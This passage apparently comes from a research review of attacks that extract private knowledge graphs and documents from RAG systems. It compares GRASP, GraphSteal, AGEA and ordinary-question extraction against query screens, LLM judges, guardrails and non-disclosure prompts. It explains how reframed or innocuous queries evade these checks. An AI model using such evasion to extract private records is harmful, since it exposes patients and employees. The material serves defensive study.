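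The reject instruction did not visibly harm the answers to the 200 ordinary questions. However, a language model wrote those questions from individual emails, two per email, so they are a weak test of false alarms. An auditor, for example, may legitimately ask for everyone who can approve payments to a supplier, which requires many relations at once. A rule strict enough to block more of the attack might also block such requests, and Song and colleagues did not measure how often it would.

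### Other tests of protective prompts

In *GraphSteal*, Gu, Mao and colleagues (2026) also found that attackers could get around a system-prompt rule. Their attack explores a graph by using each answer to choose the next question. They suggest that the user's instructions compete with the developer's, and that a long block of retrieved records may weaken a rule placed before it. Language models often make poorer use of material in the middle of a long input.

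Length alone does not explain why GPT-4o-mini failed to treat the task-reframed queries as violations in Song and colleagues' experiment. With the rule in the same place, before records from the same graph, the model refused every overt request for entities and relations, so it could still apply the rule. Competition between instructions remains a possible explanation, because the task-reframed queries also included instructions for handling the records.

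Fu and colleagues independently tested a protective prompt against two attacks, GRASP and GraphSteal, on three more retrieval systems (LightRAG, PathRAG and HippoRAG 2), with GPT-4o-mini as the answering model. The prompt reduced GRASP's F1 for typed relations by 0.4 to 3.6 points and GraphSteal's by 0.2 to 3.3. These small reductions agree with the result on Enron's emails, although the tests used public question-answering datasets drawn from Wikipedia, and the model may already have known some of the facts.

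### Whether more capable models leak more

Song and colleagues suggest that more capable models can increase the risk because they follow instructions better, including those in the disguised task. They base this on a comparison between GPT-4o-mini and the newer GPT-5-mini. Precision rose from 64.9% to 74.8% on the emails and from 50.0% to 72.5% on the medical conversations, while recall rose by only 1.5 and 3.1 points. GPT-5-mini therefore disclosed only slightly more of the true relations but mixed in far fewer false ones. This fits their explanation and makes the stolen data more useful.

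Four models are too few to establish a general trend. Only GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini share a developer, and the others differ in size, training data and safety training as well as capability. Qwen3 outscored GPT-5-mini on both datasets, but Song and colleagues give no separate measure of capability that ranks it higher. F1 also depends on both a model's ability to extract relations and its willingness to do so, so a model that extracts perfectly but refuses some queries can score the same as one that always complies but makes mistakes. All four models date from 2024 or 2025, so the results are weak evidence of how the strongest current models would behave.

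Fu and colleagues' data complicate the claim further. Without any defence, GRASP recovered fewer typed relations from Gemini 2.5 Flash than from GPT-4o-mini in four of six combinations of system and dataset, even though Gemini answered ordinary questions better in all four. On LightRAG with one dataset, Gemini scored 62.5 on ordinary answers and GPT-4o-mini scored 49.5, while the attack's F1 was 59.2 against Gemini and 84.3 against GPT-4o-mini.

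Gu and colleagues found little difference between models of very different sizes. With no protective rule, their targeted attack on hospital records scored between 87 and 92 on Llama 3 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o. Llama, thought to be by far the smallest of the three, scored between the other two on both kinds of retrieval system tested. But scores this high left little room for a stronger model to do better.

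The choice of model made a much clearer difference to attacks that were easy to recognize. Song and colleagues adapted two earlier methods, which combine a persona with an automated search for new records, to ask for relations. Under the non-disclosure rule, these scored 38.1 and 33.3 on GPT-4o-mini's email graph and 49.6 and 37.2 on Qwen3's. On GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, neither scored above 0.3. Switching from GPT-4o-mini to either of those models would have stopped both persona attacks almost completely, but the task-reframed queries would have recovered relations more accurately than before.

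## Experiments with four query screens in front of a Graph RAG system

Song and colleagues tested whether screening queries before retrieval could stop their GRASP attack. They placed four screens, one at a time, in front of a Graph RAG system: a trained classifier, an LLM judge, OpenAI's Moderation API and Amazon Bedrock Guardrails. Three reduced the leak, but none came close to ending it. Bedrock, the strictest, blocked 61.3% of the attack's queries, but reconstruction F1 fell only from 66.1 to 47.1. The results are in the revised version of their paper, *Subgraph Reconstruction Attacks on Graph RAG Deployments with Practical Defenses*, which they first released in February 2026.

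The test used a local system that imitated a commercial deployment. Owners of real services don't publish their graphs, so an outside researcher could not check which of the recovered relations were correct, and attacking a live service raises ethical and operational problems. As in the test of the non-disclosure rule, GRASP could send up to ten queries about each of 50 targets in the Enron graph, and GPT-4o-mini wrote the answers. In this graph, 50 such targets have 634 relations in total, or about thirteen each. All scores use type matching.

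### Building the screens

The trained classifier uses DistilBERT, a compact language model that takes little compute to train as a text classifier. Song and colleagues trained it to distinguish extraction queries from benign ones. The extraction queries came from four overt requests in earlier studies, two asking for the retrieved text and two for the retrieved entities and relations. The benign queries were ordinary questions to a Graph RAG system. The classifier reached 100% accuracy on its validation data.

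The LLM judge was GPT-4o-mini, which worked from written instructions instead of training examples. The instructions define extraction as an attempt to obtain the exact contents of retrieved records or to expose the graph's entities, relationships or connections. They define a benign inquiry as a genuine question about an entity or topic, such as a request for a summary, an opinion or advice. For each query, the model returns one of the two labels, a confidence between 0 and 1, and a one-sentence reason. Song and colleagues report a single block rate for the judge, so it is unclear how a different confidence threshold would have changed the result.

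They included the Moderation API as an example of a general filter for harmful content. For Bedrock, they switched on the harmful-content and prompt-attack filters and added a denied topic for knowledge-graph extraction, with sample extraction queries. They also adapted the attack query for the Bedrock test, so the Bedrock result is not strictly comparable with the other three.

### Block rates and remaining leakage

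| Screen | Information about extraction | Block rate (%) | Precision (%) | Recall (%) | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | None | 0.0 | 63.5 | 68.9 | 66.1 |
| DistilBERT classifier | Examples of overt requests | 25.9 | 47.4 | 49.0 | 48.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini judge | A written definition | 19.4 | 52.9 | 50.8 | 51.8 |
| Moderation API | None | 0.0 | 62.2 | 68.5 | 65.2 |
| Bedrock Guardrails | A denied topic with sample queries | 61.3 | 53.1 | 42.3 | 47.1 |

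The Moderation API blocked nothing, so screening cannot explain why F1 was 0.9 points lower with it than without it. GRASP chooses some of its queries partly at random, so a difference of about this size is probably due to chance. The scores are also averaged over only 50 targets, so a single target that goes from full recovery to none can lower precision and recall by up to two points each. The 1.1-point gap in F1 between Bedrock and the classifier is therefore too small to show that Bedrock protected the graph better.

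The falls of 14 to 19 points for the other three screens are much too large to be noise of this kind. They are also larger than any that Song and colleagues achieved by instructing the answering model. In the same experiment, filters on the retrieved records did slightly better than any query screen, and rate limits had almost no effect.

### Why perfect validation accuracy did not carry over

The classifier made no mistakes on its validation data but let through about three-quarters of GRASP's queries. Its extraction examples all came from four overt requests, which a classifier can tell from ordinary questions by recognising a few phrases. If the validation queries came from the same sources, as is usual, the 100% score measured how well it recognised those phrases. A task-reframed query has the same purpose as an overt request but shares little of its wording.

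Classifiers for other kinds of attack lose accuracy in the same way. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) collected 105,000 prompts from 18 public datasets. Some datasets contain attacks such as jailbreaks and prompt injections, some contain harmless requests, and some contain both. The usual method is to train a classifier on part of every dataset and test it on the rest. Fomin instead held out one whole dataset at a time, training on the others and testing on that one.

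The classifier's AUC was 0.996 with the usual test and 0.912 when whole datasets were left out of training. AUC is the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen attack higher than a randomly chosen harmless prompt, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. On one large collection of attempts to extract a protected password, accuracy fell from 99.5% to 79.4%. On another dataset it fell by only 1.2 points, presumably because the prompts resembled those in the remaining datasets.

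The classifiers also made errors on harmless text. One of Fomin's benign datasets consisted of Enron emails, the source Song and colleagues used for their graph. A classifier trained on some of these emails wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of the others, while one trained on none of them flagged 17%. A company that buys or builds a classifier should therefore expect more false alarms on its own staff's writing than the developer found in testing.

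Fomin's main classifiers use a language model's internal activations, whereas DistilBERT uses the text of the query. Fomin also tested two ready-made text classifiers closer in design to DistilBERT, but neither offered a usable compromise between catching attacks and letting harmless prompts through. One wrongly flagged 4.2% of harmless prompts but caught only 8% of injections hidden in documents. The other caught 99.8% of attacks but wrongly flagged 82.4% of harmless prompts.

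Song and colleagues' result is more extreme than most of Fomin's. Their classifier trained on only four requests, and the test attack was outside that set by design. The 25.9% block rate is therefore a poor guide to what trained classifiers can do in general, but it shows that a validation score is of little use when the extraction examples contain only overt requests.

### The judge's label depends on the wording

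The GPT-4o-mini judge blocked fewer queries than any screen except the Moderation API. This is somewhat surprising because its instructions mention attempts to expose entities, relationships and connections, which GRASP's queries ask for. But, as with the non-disclosure rule, a judge that applied this definition literally would also block ordinary questions about who reports to whom. The instructions leave the model to decide whether a request is a "genuine question", and a query framed as legitimate work is more likely to pass as one.

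The judge still reduced leakage more than instructing GPT-4o-mini to reject extraction attempts while answering, which left an F1 of 60.1. The judge's single task and short input may have helped, but the two setups also used different instructions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of a separate judge.

Qi and colleagues tested a similar judge on RAG systems that retrieve passages, using six attacks and four datasets. Their judge, also a language model without special training, answered yes or no to whether a query was malicious. It blocked most queries from the five attacks that included a command to reproduce the retrieved text, but was ineffective against the sixth, which asked questions without such a command. They conclude that this kind of screen depends on the query showing malicious intent.

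The wording of the judge's instructions can matter as much as the choice of model. Fomin gave Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, four different sets of instructions for detecting attacks and ran each on about 10,000 prompts. It caught between 11% and 93% of the hidden injections, depending on the instructions. The set that caught 93% also made it flag 91% of the harmless emails in one dataset, too many for any company to use those instructions. Song and colleagues tried one set of instructions, which blocked 19.4% of GRASP's queries. Another set might have blocked far more, possibly along with a large share of ordinary queries.

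### What Bedrock's block rate includes

Three kinds of filter together produced Bedrock's 61.3% block rate, and Song and colleagues do not report how many queries each one blocked. The harmful-content filters probably contributed little, since they cover much the same kinds of harm as the Moderation API, which blocked nothing, so most of the blocks probably came from the prompt-attack filter and the denied topic. A company that switches on Bedrock's fixed filters but does not define a denied topic for extraction may not get the same block rate.

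One advantage of the denied topic over the other screens was that it combined a description of extraction with sample queries, whereas the classifier had only examples and the judge had only a definition. But Song and colleagues also adapted the query, so the experiment cannot show how much of Bedrock's higher block rate came from that combination.

### How a few successful queries expose most of a neighbourhood

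GRASP's first few queries leak much more of the graph than its later ones, so blocking 61.3% of queries is a weaker defence than it would be if every query leaked an equal share. In the earlier test that allowed only three queries per target, with the non-disclosure rule in place and no screen, GRASP had a precision of 69.4% and a recall of 58.1%, for an F1 of 63.2. Ten queries raised recall to 66.4% but lowered precision to 64.9%. The attacker thus gets seven-eighths of the ten-query recall from the first three queries, and the other seven mostly add a few remaining relations and some false ones.

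This happens because one query can retrieve up to ten relations, and a typical target has about thirteen. After a few answers, the attacker has most of the relations that the retriever readily selects.

Song and colleagues use this result to explain why Bedrock left so much exposed. Suppose that each of ten queries has the same 38.7% chance of passing and that each outcome is independent of the others. On average, 3.9 queries will pass. The probability that at least three pass is one minus the probabilities of zero, one and two:

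P(at least 3 pass) = 1 − (0.613¹⁰ + 10 × 0.387 × 0.613⁹ + 45 × 0.387² × 0.613⁸)

= 1 − (0.007 + 0.047 + 0.134) ≈ 0.81.

So for about four in five targets, the attacker would get at least as many answers as in the three-query test. The same calculation gives the block rate a screen would need.

| Block rate | Average number passing, out of ten | Chance that at least one passes | Chance that at least three pass |
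| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 19.4% (judge) | 8.1 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 25.9% (classifier) | 7.4 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 61.3% (Bedrock) | 3.9 | 99.3% | 81% |
| 90% | 1.0 | 65% | 7% |
| 99% | 0.1 | 10% | 0.01% |

A screen that blocked 90% of queries would usually limit the attacker to one or two answers per target. That could still be too many, because one answer may contain a patient's diagnosis or most of a small graph neighbourhood. The screen would have to block about 99.5% of queries to leave less than a 5% chance that any gets through.

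### Testing the assumption of independence

Results with the other screens contradict the assumption of independence. With the classifier, an average of 7.4 queries out of ten should pass, so under that assumption at least three should pass for nearly every target. Based on the three-query test, F1 should then stay at about 63 or higher. It fell to 48.2, almost as low as with Bedrock, although the classifier blocked fewer than half as many queries. With the judge, F1 should also have stayed at 63 or higher, but it fell to 51.8.

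One explanation is that the classifier mostly blocked queries about certain targets. If it blocked every query about 13 of the 50 targets (26%) and none about the other 37, average precision and recall would each fall by about 26%, provided that a target with no recovered relations counts as zero. The next table shows the scores each screen would produce under this pattern, calculated by multiplying the undefended scores by the share of queries that passed.

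| Screen | Actual precision / recall / F1 | If it blocked whole targets | F1 if blocks were independent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Classifier | 47.4 / 49.0 / 48.2 | 47.1 / 51.1 / 49.0 | At least 63 |
| Judge | 52.9 / 50.8 / 51.8 | 51.2 / 55.5 / 53.3 | At least 63 |
| Bedrock | 53.1 / 42.3 / 47.1 | 24.6 / 26.7 / 25.6 | At least 51 |

In the last column, any target with three or more successful queries counts as having leaked as much as in the three-query test, and any other target as having leaked nothing.

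The classifier's results closely match whole-target blocking on all three measures. The fall in precision is the strongest evidence. When Song and colleagues allowed fewer queries, precision rose because the attacker made fewer attempts to find leftover relations. If the classifier had removed a quarter of the queries at random, precision should have held steady or risen. Instead it fell by a quarter, as it would if a quarter of the targets had yielded nothing.

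GRASP's design makes such clustering likely. Its first few queries about a target have identical wording, so a classifier that blocks one of them will block the rest. The attack also stops early on a target if it keeps finding nothing new. Early queries about two targets differ mainly in the target's name, so if the classifier's score for this wording was close to its cut-off, the name alone could have decided whether a query was blocked. Dana Reyes's relationships would then be safe and Tom Hale's exposed for reasons unrelated to how sensitive their records are.

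The blocked queries may instead have been mostly the productive early ones, with later ones getting through. This would hurt the attacker more than losing the same number at random. It might also reduce precision, since GRASP's answers are most accurate in its second to fourth attempts. Results for each target would distinguish the two explanations, but Song and colleagues report only averages.

Most of Bedrock's blocks must have been spread across targets that also leaked, as the independence calculation assumes. If 61.3% of the targets had yielded nothing, F1 would have been about 26, but it was 47.1. The independence calculation predicts an F1 of at least 51, so a mixture of scattered blocks and fully blocked targets would fit better. If Bedrock blocked every query about eight of the 50 targets, average precision would be about 53%, very close to the actual figure, with recall of about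 50% on the remaining 42. The adapted query may also have extracted less from each answer, which would lower the scores even if the blocks were not concentrated on particular targets.

Two screens can thus produce the same average F1 while protecting a graph very differently. The classifier may have left most targets fully exposed and a minority fully protected, while Bedrock seems to have made nearly every target somewhat harder to extract. The classifier's result would offer little assurance to a hospital that must avoid disclosing any patient's full record. An evaluation should therefore report how much leaked for each target, as well as the block rate and average F1.

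### Blocks as a warning

In the experiment, blocking a query did not stop the attacker from sending more. A real provider could also respond to a block by suspending the account or sending its recent queries to a reviewer, which would make even an imperfect screen much more useful. If each query were blocked independently at Bedrock's rate, an attacker would get an average of 0.6 queries through before the first block.

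This benefit would be smaller if the blocks clustered on certain targets. If the classifier blocks all queries about roughly one target in four and none about the others, an attacker working through a list would extract an average of nearly three complete targets before meeting a block. An attacker could also use the blocks as feedback for rewording the query. GRASP adapts to what it has already found, but Song and colleagues did not have it learn to evade each screen, so a determined attacker might do better than these results indicate. Fomin cites earlier work in which adaptive attackers got past twelve recent defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection.

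Suspending an account at its first block is only practical if the screen rarely blocks legitimate users, but Song and colleagues report no false-positive rate for any of the four screens. The classifier's perfect validation score implies no false alarms on the ordinary questions in that set, but those were probably the easiest cases. A legitimate request for many relations at once, such as an auditor's, looks much like a task-reframed query. Without a test on such requests, Bedrock's 61.3% block rate is hard to interpret, because a screen that blocked queries at random could achieve the same rate.

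### Retrained classifiers and stronger judges

Retraining the classifier on task-reframed queries would probably let it catch GRASP much more often, because the attack's queries contain instructions for handling records, which few ordinary questions do. It would still be unclear how well the classifier could catch attacks disguised in other ways. Fomin tried seven standard techniques for helping a classifier cope with unfamiliar datasets, and none came close to removing the loss of accuracy. A classifier trained only on reframed attacks and simple questions might also learn to treat every detailed data request as an attack.

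Adding harmless examples that closely resemble attacks to a detector's training data can reduce false alarms. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) describes this approach for detectors that use a model's internal activations. A standard detector scored near 1.00 on the usual test but often flagged an attack's harmless twin. Adding such twins to the training data reduced false alarms on them from 57% to 22%. With a better classifier and a fuller set of matched examples, the AUC for telling an attack from its twin rose from 0.87 to 0.98.

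The new detector improved on the standard one mainly in applications that were part of its training, where it stopped 95% of successful attacks, compared with 79%. In new applications, it stopped 82%, compared with 80%. For Graph RAG, the equivalent twins would be real requests from auditors, analysts and other staff who need many records at once. A provider would probably have to collect these from its own users, because organisations differ on which requests are excessive.

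A stronger judge might also improve on the 19.4%. GPT-4o-mini is a low-cost OpenAI model from 2024. A current model might notice that a request covers every relation of one person, however the user describes the task. But it might also be more willing to accept a plausible business reason. Qi and colleagues' objection would still apply, since the same request could come from an auditor or a thief. A test of a stronger judge would need to include both kinds of user, to weigh a higher block rate against the legitimate work it stopped.

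### Replication

Other researchers have confirmed that GRASP works, but the published follow-ups have not repeated the screening test. Fu and colleagues tested GRASP with GPT-4o-mini and no defence, and its F1 for typed relations ranged from 62.5 to 84.3. Song and colleagues' score of 66.1 is near the bottom of that range, although Fu and colleagues' looser matching of relation types may account for some of the higher scores. None of the four existing defences that Fu and colleagues compared screens queries. Gu and colleagues tried a limit on answer length and a protective prompt, but no screen.

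The screening figures come from one email graph and one answering model. The block rates might change little with another answering model, because the screens judge the query and GRASP's early queries do not depend on earlier answers. Leakage could change more, because GRASP scored much higher on Claude Haiku 4.5 than on GPT-4o-mini under the non-disclosure rule. The same number of successful queries would therefore probably recover more from Claude. A medical graph could also change the block rates, since a judge might block requests about a named patient more often than requests about an energy trader.

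A test on passage-based RAG offers some indirect support. *SNAPRAG* (2026) used Llama Guard 3, an earlier version of Meta's classifier, to check each prompt after retrieval and before it reached the answering model. The check covered the retrieved documents as well as the user's query, so it had more information than a query screen. As in Song and colleagues' experiment, a blocked query still counted towards the attacker's limit. With the check in place, the share of the knowledge base that the attack recovered fell by 17.8, 11.7 and 4.0 percentage points on three of the five systems tested, and by less than one point on the other two.

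## Experiments with extraction through ordinary questions

A task-reframed query still includes instructions for handling the records, which a screen could detect. An attacker could instead ask only questions that any user might ask and piece the answers together afterwards. Wang, Qu and colleagues (2026), a different team from the Wang and colleagues who add false facts to stored graphs, tested this approach in *Silent Leaks* on RAG systems that retrieve passages. A defence that completely stopped three overt attacks had almost no effect on the ordinary questions. Results on graphs conflict. One team recovered about 2% of a graph's relations with a method of this kind, while another reports recovering over 90% of the graph with conversational queries.

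### Ordinary questions and an input defence

The attacker in *Silent Leaks* knows only the system's general subject, such as medicine. A program sends the system a question about a concept in that field, then uses the answer to choose a related concept it has not yet covered. It avoids concepts that have led to refusals. The questions contain no requests for documents or instructions on how to reply.

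Wang and colleagues allowed 256 questions per test and used five collections: medical conversations from HealthCareMagic, questions about the Harry Potter books, entries about Pokémon, legal contracts, and 5.3 million passages on mixed topics. For comparison, they ran three overt attacks that use prompt injection or jailbreaks to make the model copy out what it retrieved.

The input defence consisted of two query screens and an added instruction. A language model judged the intent of each query, and a keyword filter looked for suspicious terms. If either one flagged the query, the system gave no answer. Otherwise, the query went to the answering model with an instruction to use only the relevant parts of the retrieved text and to ignore malicious requests.

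The table gives the share of queries that received an answer when Llama 3.1 8B was the answering model.

| Collection | Overt attacks, no defence | Overt attacks, defence on | Ordinary questions, no defence | Ordinary questions, defence on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Medical conversations | 48–99% | 0% | 92% | 92% |
| Harry Potter | 33–100% | 0% | 78% | 77% |
| Pokémon | 29–98% | 0% | 69% | 59% |
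| Mixed topics | 35–96% | 0% | 89% | 86% |
| Legal contracts | 23–98% | 0% | 94% | 93% |

Wang and colleagues count an answer as effective if neither the model nor a filter refused it, so some of these answers may have been of little use to an attacker. On the medical data, 8% of the ordinary questions went unanswered with or without the defence, which suggests that the two screens blocked almost none of them. The only sizeable drop, 10 points on the Pokémon data, did not recur when Wang and colleagues changed the model that matches questions to documents.

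Qi and colleagues failed to stop this attack with an LLM judge in their benchmark, published at KDD 2026. They show the results only as a bar chart averaged over four datasets, so the exact block rates are unknown, but the pattern matches the one in *Silent Leaks*. A system-prompt rule against revealing private content was also less effective against this attack than against the others.

Neither team reports how often its screen flagged legitimate users. The nearest evidence is a test of the Pokémon system on ordinary tasks. With the input defence on, accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell from 94% to 92%, and the similarity between its open-ended answers and the reference answers fell from 0.67 to 0.57. The defence therefore made the system somewhat worse for normal use, even though it barely affected the attack.

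### How much the answers disclose

A system that answers ordinary questions is doing its job, so the answer rate does not show how much leaked. Wang and colleagues also report extraction efficiency:

efficiency = distinct documents retrieved for answered questions / (documents per question × number of questions).

The system passed four documents to the model per question, so 256 questions could reach at most 1,024. Efficiency is the share of that maximum reached. On the medical data with the defence on, it was 0.88, or about 900 documents, which is only 0.8% of the collection's 112,000 records. The Pokémon collection has about 1,270 entries, so an efficiency of 0.56 there covers roughly 45% of it. The paper's claim of extracting over 91% of text chunks refers to this efficiency, not to the share of a whole collection.

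Efficiency also counts a document as extracted if the system retrieved it for an answered question, whether or not the answer repeated any of it. Other measures suggest the answers disclosed much less than full documents. On a scale from 0 to 1, their overlap in wording with the closest retrieved document averaged 0.27 on the medical data. The most literal overt attack scored 0.96 with no defence.

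Some of the information in the answers was general knowledge. When Wang and colleagues put the same medical questions to the model without the database, its answers had a semantic similarity to the documents of 0.58, compared with 0.71 with the database. Similarity alone therefore overstates how much the attacker gained from the database. In a test on BBC articles published after the model's training data ended, the system answered 78% of the questions, with a similarity of 0.70, so the attack can also obtain material the model did not already know.

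A more practical test used the answers to 512 questions to build a substitute Pokémon system. With the input defence on, the substitute got 43% of multiple-choice questions right, while substitutes built from two of the overt attacks got none right. The original system scored 94% in a related test. A copy that is right less than half the time may still be a loss for a company that sells access to its data, though a rival would struggle to sell it as an equal product.

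Qi and colleagues found the attack much less efficient. Distinct documents made up an average of 24.5% of its retrievals over four datasets, compared with 60.9% for DGEA, the best overt attack. Wang and colleagues found the reverse on the medical data, with 87% for ordinary questions and 41% for DGEA. The datasets and retrieval settings differ, but Qi and colleagues' measure doesn't require the system to answer, so if anything it should give higher figures. Their benchmark therefore supports the finding that screens miss ordinary questions, but not the claim that such questions cover a collection faster than overt attacks.

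### Detectors built for this attack

Wang and colleagues also built two detectors to test whether a defence designed for their attack would do better. The first, a sequence detector, is a small neural network that checks a series of queries for unusual patterns. They trained it on data from the attacks and on conversations between people and RAG systems. Unlike the DistilBERT classifier that Song and colleagues tested on a graph, it was apparently trained on examples of the attack it was meant to detect.

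The second, a semantic detector, adapts a firewall for RAG systems described by Yao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *ControlNET*. ControlNET uses a language model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while processing text. The deployer first collects a sample of each user's legitimate queries and stores the activations they produce. For a new query q, the firewall adds up the squared distances between its activations f(q) and those of the stored queries q₁, q₂ and so on:

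shift(q) = Σⱼ ‖f(q) − f(qⱼ)‖².

A large shift means that the query is unlike the user's normal ones, and a decision tree uses the shift to accept or reject the query. The original ControlNET sits between the retriever and the answering model, and computes the activations from the query and the retrieved passages together. It therefore acts later than query screening and uses more information.

Yao and colleagues tested ControlNET on 1,000 overt prompts for private data and obtained an AUC (the measure Fomin used, where 0.5 is chance) between 0.98 and 1.00. But when they replaced five words in each prompt with synonyms, the AUC fell by more than 0.1 in every test. They attribute the drop to the detector's sensitivity to particular names in the prompts.

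ControlNET also did less well when the requests looked normal. In a simulated hospital with four staff roles, some users asked for records belonging to another role, such as a doctor asking about finances. The AUC was about 0.91, but only 67% to 72% of decisions were correct. Yao and colleagues attribute this to the similarity between the different roles' material. An attacker who asks medical questions of a medical system is even harder to detect this way, because legitimate users' medical questions define what counts as normal.

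The two detectors in *Silent Leaks* show the same contrast. The last two columns give the share of attacks caught at false-positive rates of 1% and 10%.

| Attack | Detector | AUC | Caught at 1% | Caught at 10% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DGEA (overt, jailbreak) | Sequence | 1.00 | 100% | 100% |
| DGEA (overt, jailbreak) | Semantic | 1.00 | 100% | 99% |
| RAG-Thief (overt, prompt injection) | Sequence | 1.00 | 100% | 100% |
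| RAG-Thief (overt, prompt injection) | Semantic | 0.99 | 97% | 99% |
| Ordinary questions | Sequence | 0.76 | 3% | 24% |
| Ordinary questions | Semantic | 0.75 | 0% | 11% |

(The semantic detector's drop from 100% to 99% on DGEA must be a small error, since a looser threshold cannot catch fewer attacks.)

AUC summarises a detector's performance over every possible threshold, so an AUC of 0.76 does not mean that the detector catches three-quarters of attacks. A deployer has to choose one threshold. For a 1% false-positive rate, it is the score that only 1% of legitimate traffic exceeds, and the catch rate is the share of attacks that score above it. Flagging traffic at random would catch 1% of attacks at a 1% false-positive rate and 10% at a 10% rate. The semantic detector did about as well as chance, and the sequence detector caught only 2.4 times as many attacks as chance at the 10% rate.

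Most of the AUC, the area under the curve of catch rate against false-positive rate, comes from settings that few companies would accept. For the sequence detector, the part of the curve up to a 10% false-positive rate contributes at most 0.10 × 0.24 = 0.024, because the catch rate there is no higher than 24%. The other 0.736 comes from false-positive rates above 10%, where the catch rate must average about 82%. To reach such catch rates, a company would have to flag more than one in ten legitimate users, and probably many more. The scores might help a reviewer decide which logs to read first, but they are too weak for automatic blocking, even before allowing for how rare attackers are.

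These are only two detectors, and Wang and colleagues had an interest in showing that their attack evades them. A better detector may be possible. The sequence detector's failure is more informative, because that detector could use a user's history as well as the latest question.

### Recovering a graph through ordinary questions

These tests measured text extraction. An attacker who wants a knowledge graph also needs to know which entities are connected and how, which an answer in ordinary prose may not make clear. In Qi and colleagues' benchmark, storing documents as triplets instead of passages gave the model more private information per retrieved token, but this does not show how much of it the model would disclose in an ordinary answer.

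In *Query-Efficient Agentic Graph Extraction Attacks on GraphRAG Systems*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared the ordinary-question method from *Silent Leaks* with their own attack, AGEA, on graphs built from cancer-treatment guidelines and from a book about community farming. AGEA explicitly asks for entities and relations in a structured form, and it uses a record of what it has found to choose the next query. Each attack could send 1,000 queries, and DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote the answers. The code for the *Silent Leaks* method was unavailable, so Yang and colleagues reimplemented it from the paper's description.

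| Graph and software | Relations recovered, ordinary questions | Relations recovered, AGEA | Entities recovered, ordinary questions | Entities recovered, AGEA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Medical, GraphRAG | 2.31% | 80.16% | 14.27% | 87.09% |
| Medical, LightRAG | 5.88% | 95.90% | 15.95% | 96.42% |
| Farming, GraphRAG | 5.75% | 84.13% | 18.41% | 84.67% |
| Farming, LightRAG | 7.71% | 87.11% | 19.39% | 88.05% |

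The medical graph in GraphRAG has 2,334 relations, so the 2.31% recovered is about 54 of them. Precision was even lower, at 0.78%, so those 54 were mixed into a list of roughly 6,900 supposed relations. An attacker could do little with that list without some other way to check it. AGEA recovered about 1,870 relations with a precision of 61%.

The subject probably contributed to the low precision. Cancer guidelines are public, and a language model already knows a lot about cancer, so its answers would include true medical facts that were not in the graph. Yang and colleagues used another model to turn every answer into a list of relations, and each extra fact would have counted as an error. The score also depends on how faithfully they reproduced the method. The method was designed to collect knowledge in prose, so even a perfect copy might have done badly on this test.

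Gu and colleagues obtained a very different result with GraphSteal, in which an attacker asks about one entity's connections and then about the entities named in the answer. They tested it on MIMIC-IV, a database of de-identified hospital records, and on Freebase, a general-knowledge graph. It recovered 91% to 96% of the entities in the hospital graphs and 89% to 93% in the Freebase graphs, depending on the answering model and the retrieval system.

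These percentages count entities, so they are not comparable with AGEA's 80.16% of relations. An attacker who named every patient and drug but connected none of them would score 100%. Gu and colleagues also measured structure in two ways. The size of the largest part shared by the stolen and original graphs was 92% to 97% on the hospital data, and the number of changes needed to turn one graph into the other was 5% to 10% of the maximum possible. The attack therefore recovered most of the connections too, although neither measure gives the share of relations recovered. Entity recovery is the only score that both papers report, and it was 91% or more for GraphSteal, compared with 14% to 19% for the ordinary questions in Yang and colleagues' test.

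GraphSteal succeeded partly because many of the graphs were small. Gu and colleagues split their data into smaller graphs, and nearly two-thirds of the hospital graphs had 1,000 entities or fewer. On the hospital data, GraphSteal recovered 92% of entities from graphs of 100 to 500 entities but 64% from those with more than 5,000. About a fifth of the Freebase graphs were classed as large, and it recovered 63% of entities from those. The average could not reach 89% with that mix of sizes and those recovery rates, so the headline results probably come from smaller graphs or different settings. AGEA also did less well on a large graph of 8,259 entities from twenty novels, where it recovered 61% of the entities and 53% of the relations even with 2,000 queries.

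Size cannot explain the whole gap, because the medical graph where ordinary questions did so badly had only 1,415 entities. Two other differences probably matter more. GraphSteal's queries are about named entities, which leads the retriever straight to their neighbourhoods, whereas the queries in *Silent Leaks* are about general concepts. The hospital data was also private, so the model had to rely on the retrieved records. Gu and colleagues found that recovery was more accurate on hospital records than on Freebase, which overlaps with what models learn in training.

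It is also unclear how ordinary GraphSteal's queries are. The printed example of a targeted attack is a short series of plain clinical questions. However, the prompts the paper describes for recovering a whole graph encourage the model to give a full account of an entity's connections, and elsewhere the paper mentions adversarial prompts that override the system's instructions. The attack may therefore fall between an ordinary question and a task-reframed query.

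Neither team put a query screen in front of its system. Yang and colleagues leave monitoring, query rewriting and response filtering to future work. Gu and colleagues tested only two defences, the protective system prompt and a limit on answer length. Cutting the limit from 200 tokens to 100 noticeably reduced recovery, mainly on large graphs where entities have many connections. On small graphs, a short answer could still contain most of a neighbourhood. The limit also truncated answers for legitimate users, and an attacker could get around it by asking for the rest. Unlike a screen, it does not depend on recognising the attacker's intent.

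### Concealment and yield

Yang and colleagues' results suggest that asking for structure gives the attacker a cleaner and more complete copy of the graph, but also adds wording to the query that a screen could learn to recognize. AGEA is an extreme case because it attaches the same overt request to every query. Yang and colleagues adapted that request from one that Liu and colleagues had tuned for Graph RAG. GPT-4o-mini refused Liu and colleagues' version every time under Song and colleagues' non-disclosure rule. A classifier trained on a few examples would probably catch AGEA's request too. AGEA's recovery of 80% or more therefore measures what an unprotected system leaks.

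Yang and colleagues also varied the attached request. With 250 queries on the medical graph, the full version, which specifies the structure of the answer, recovered 47% of the relations. Two shorter overt requests recovered 27% and 34%, although the second had higher precision than the full version (81% against 69%).

The request for structure was not enough by itself. When Yang and colleagues kept it but limited the attack to broad queries for finding new entities, the attack recovered 11% of the relations. Most of AGEA's advantage depends on following up on entities it has already found. An attacker could also do that with ordinary questions, so the gap between 2.31% and 80.16% overstates how much extraction an attacker would lose by concealing the attack.

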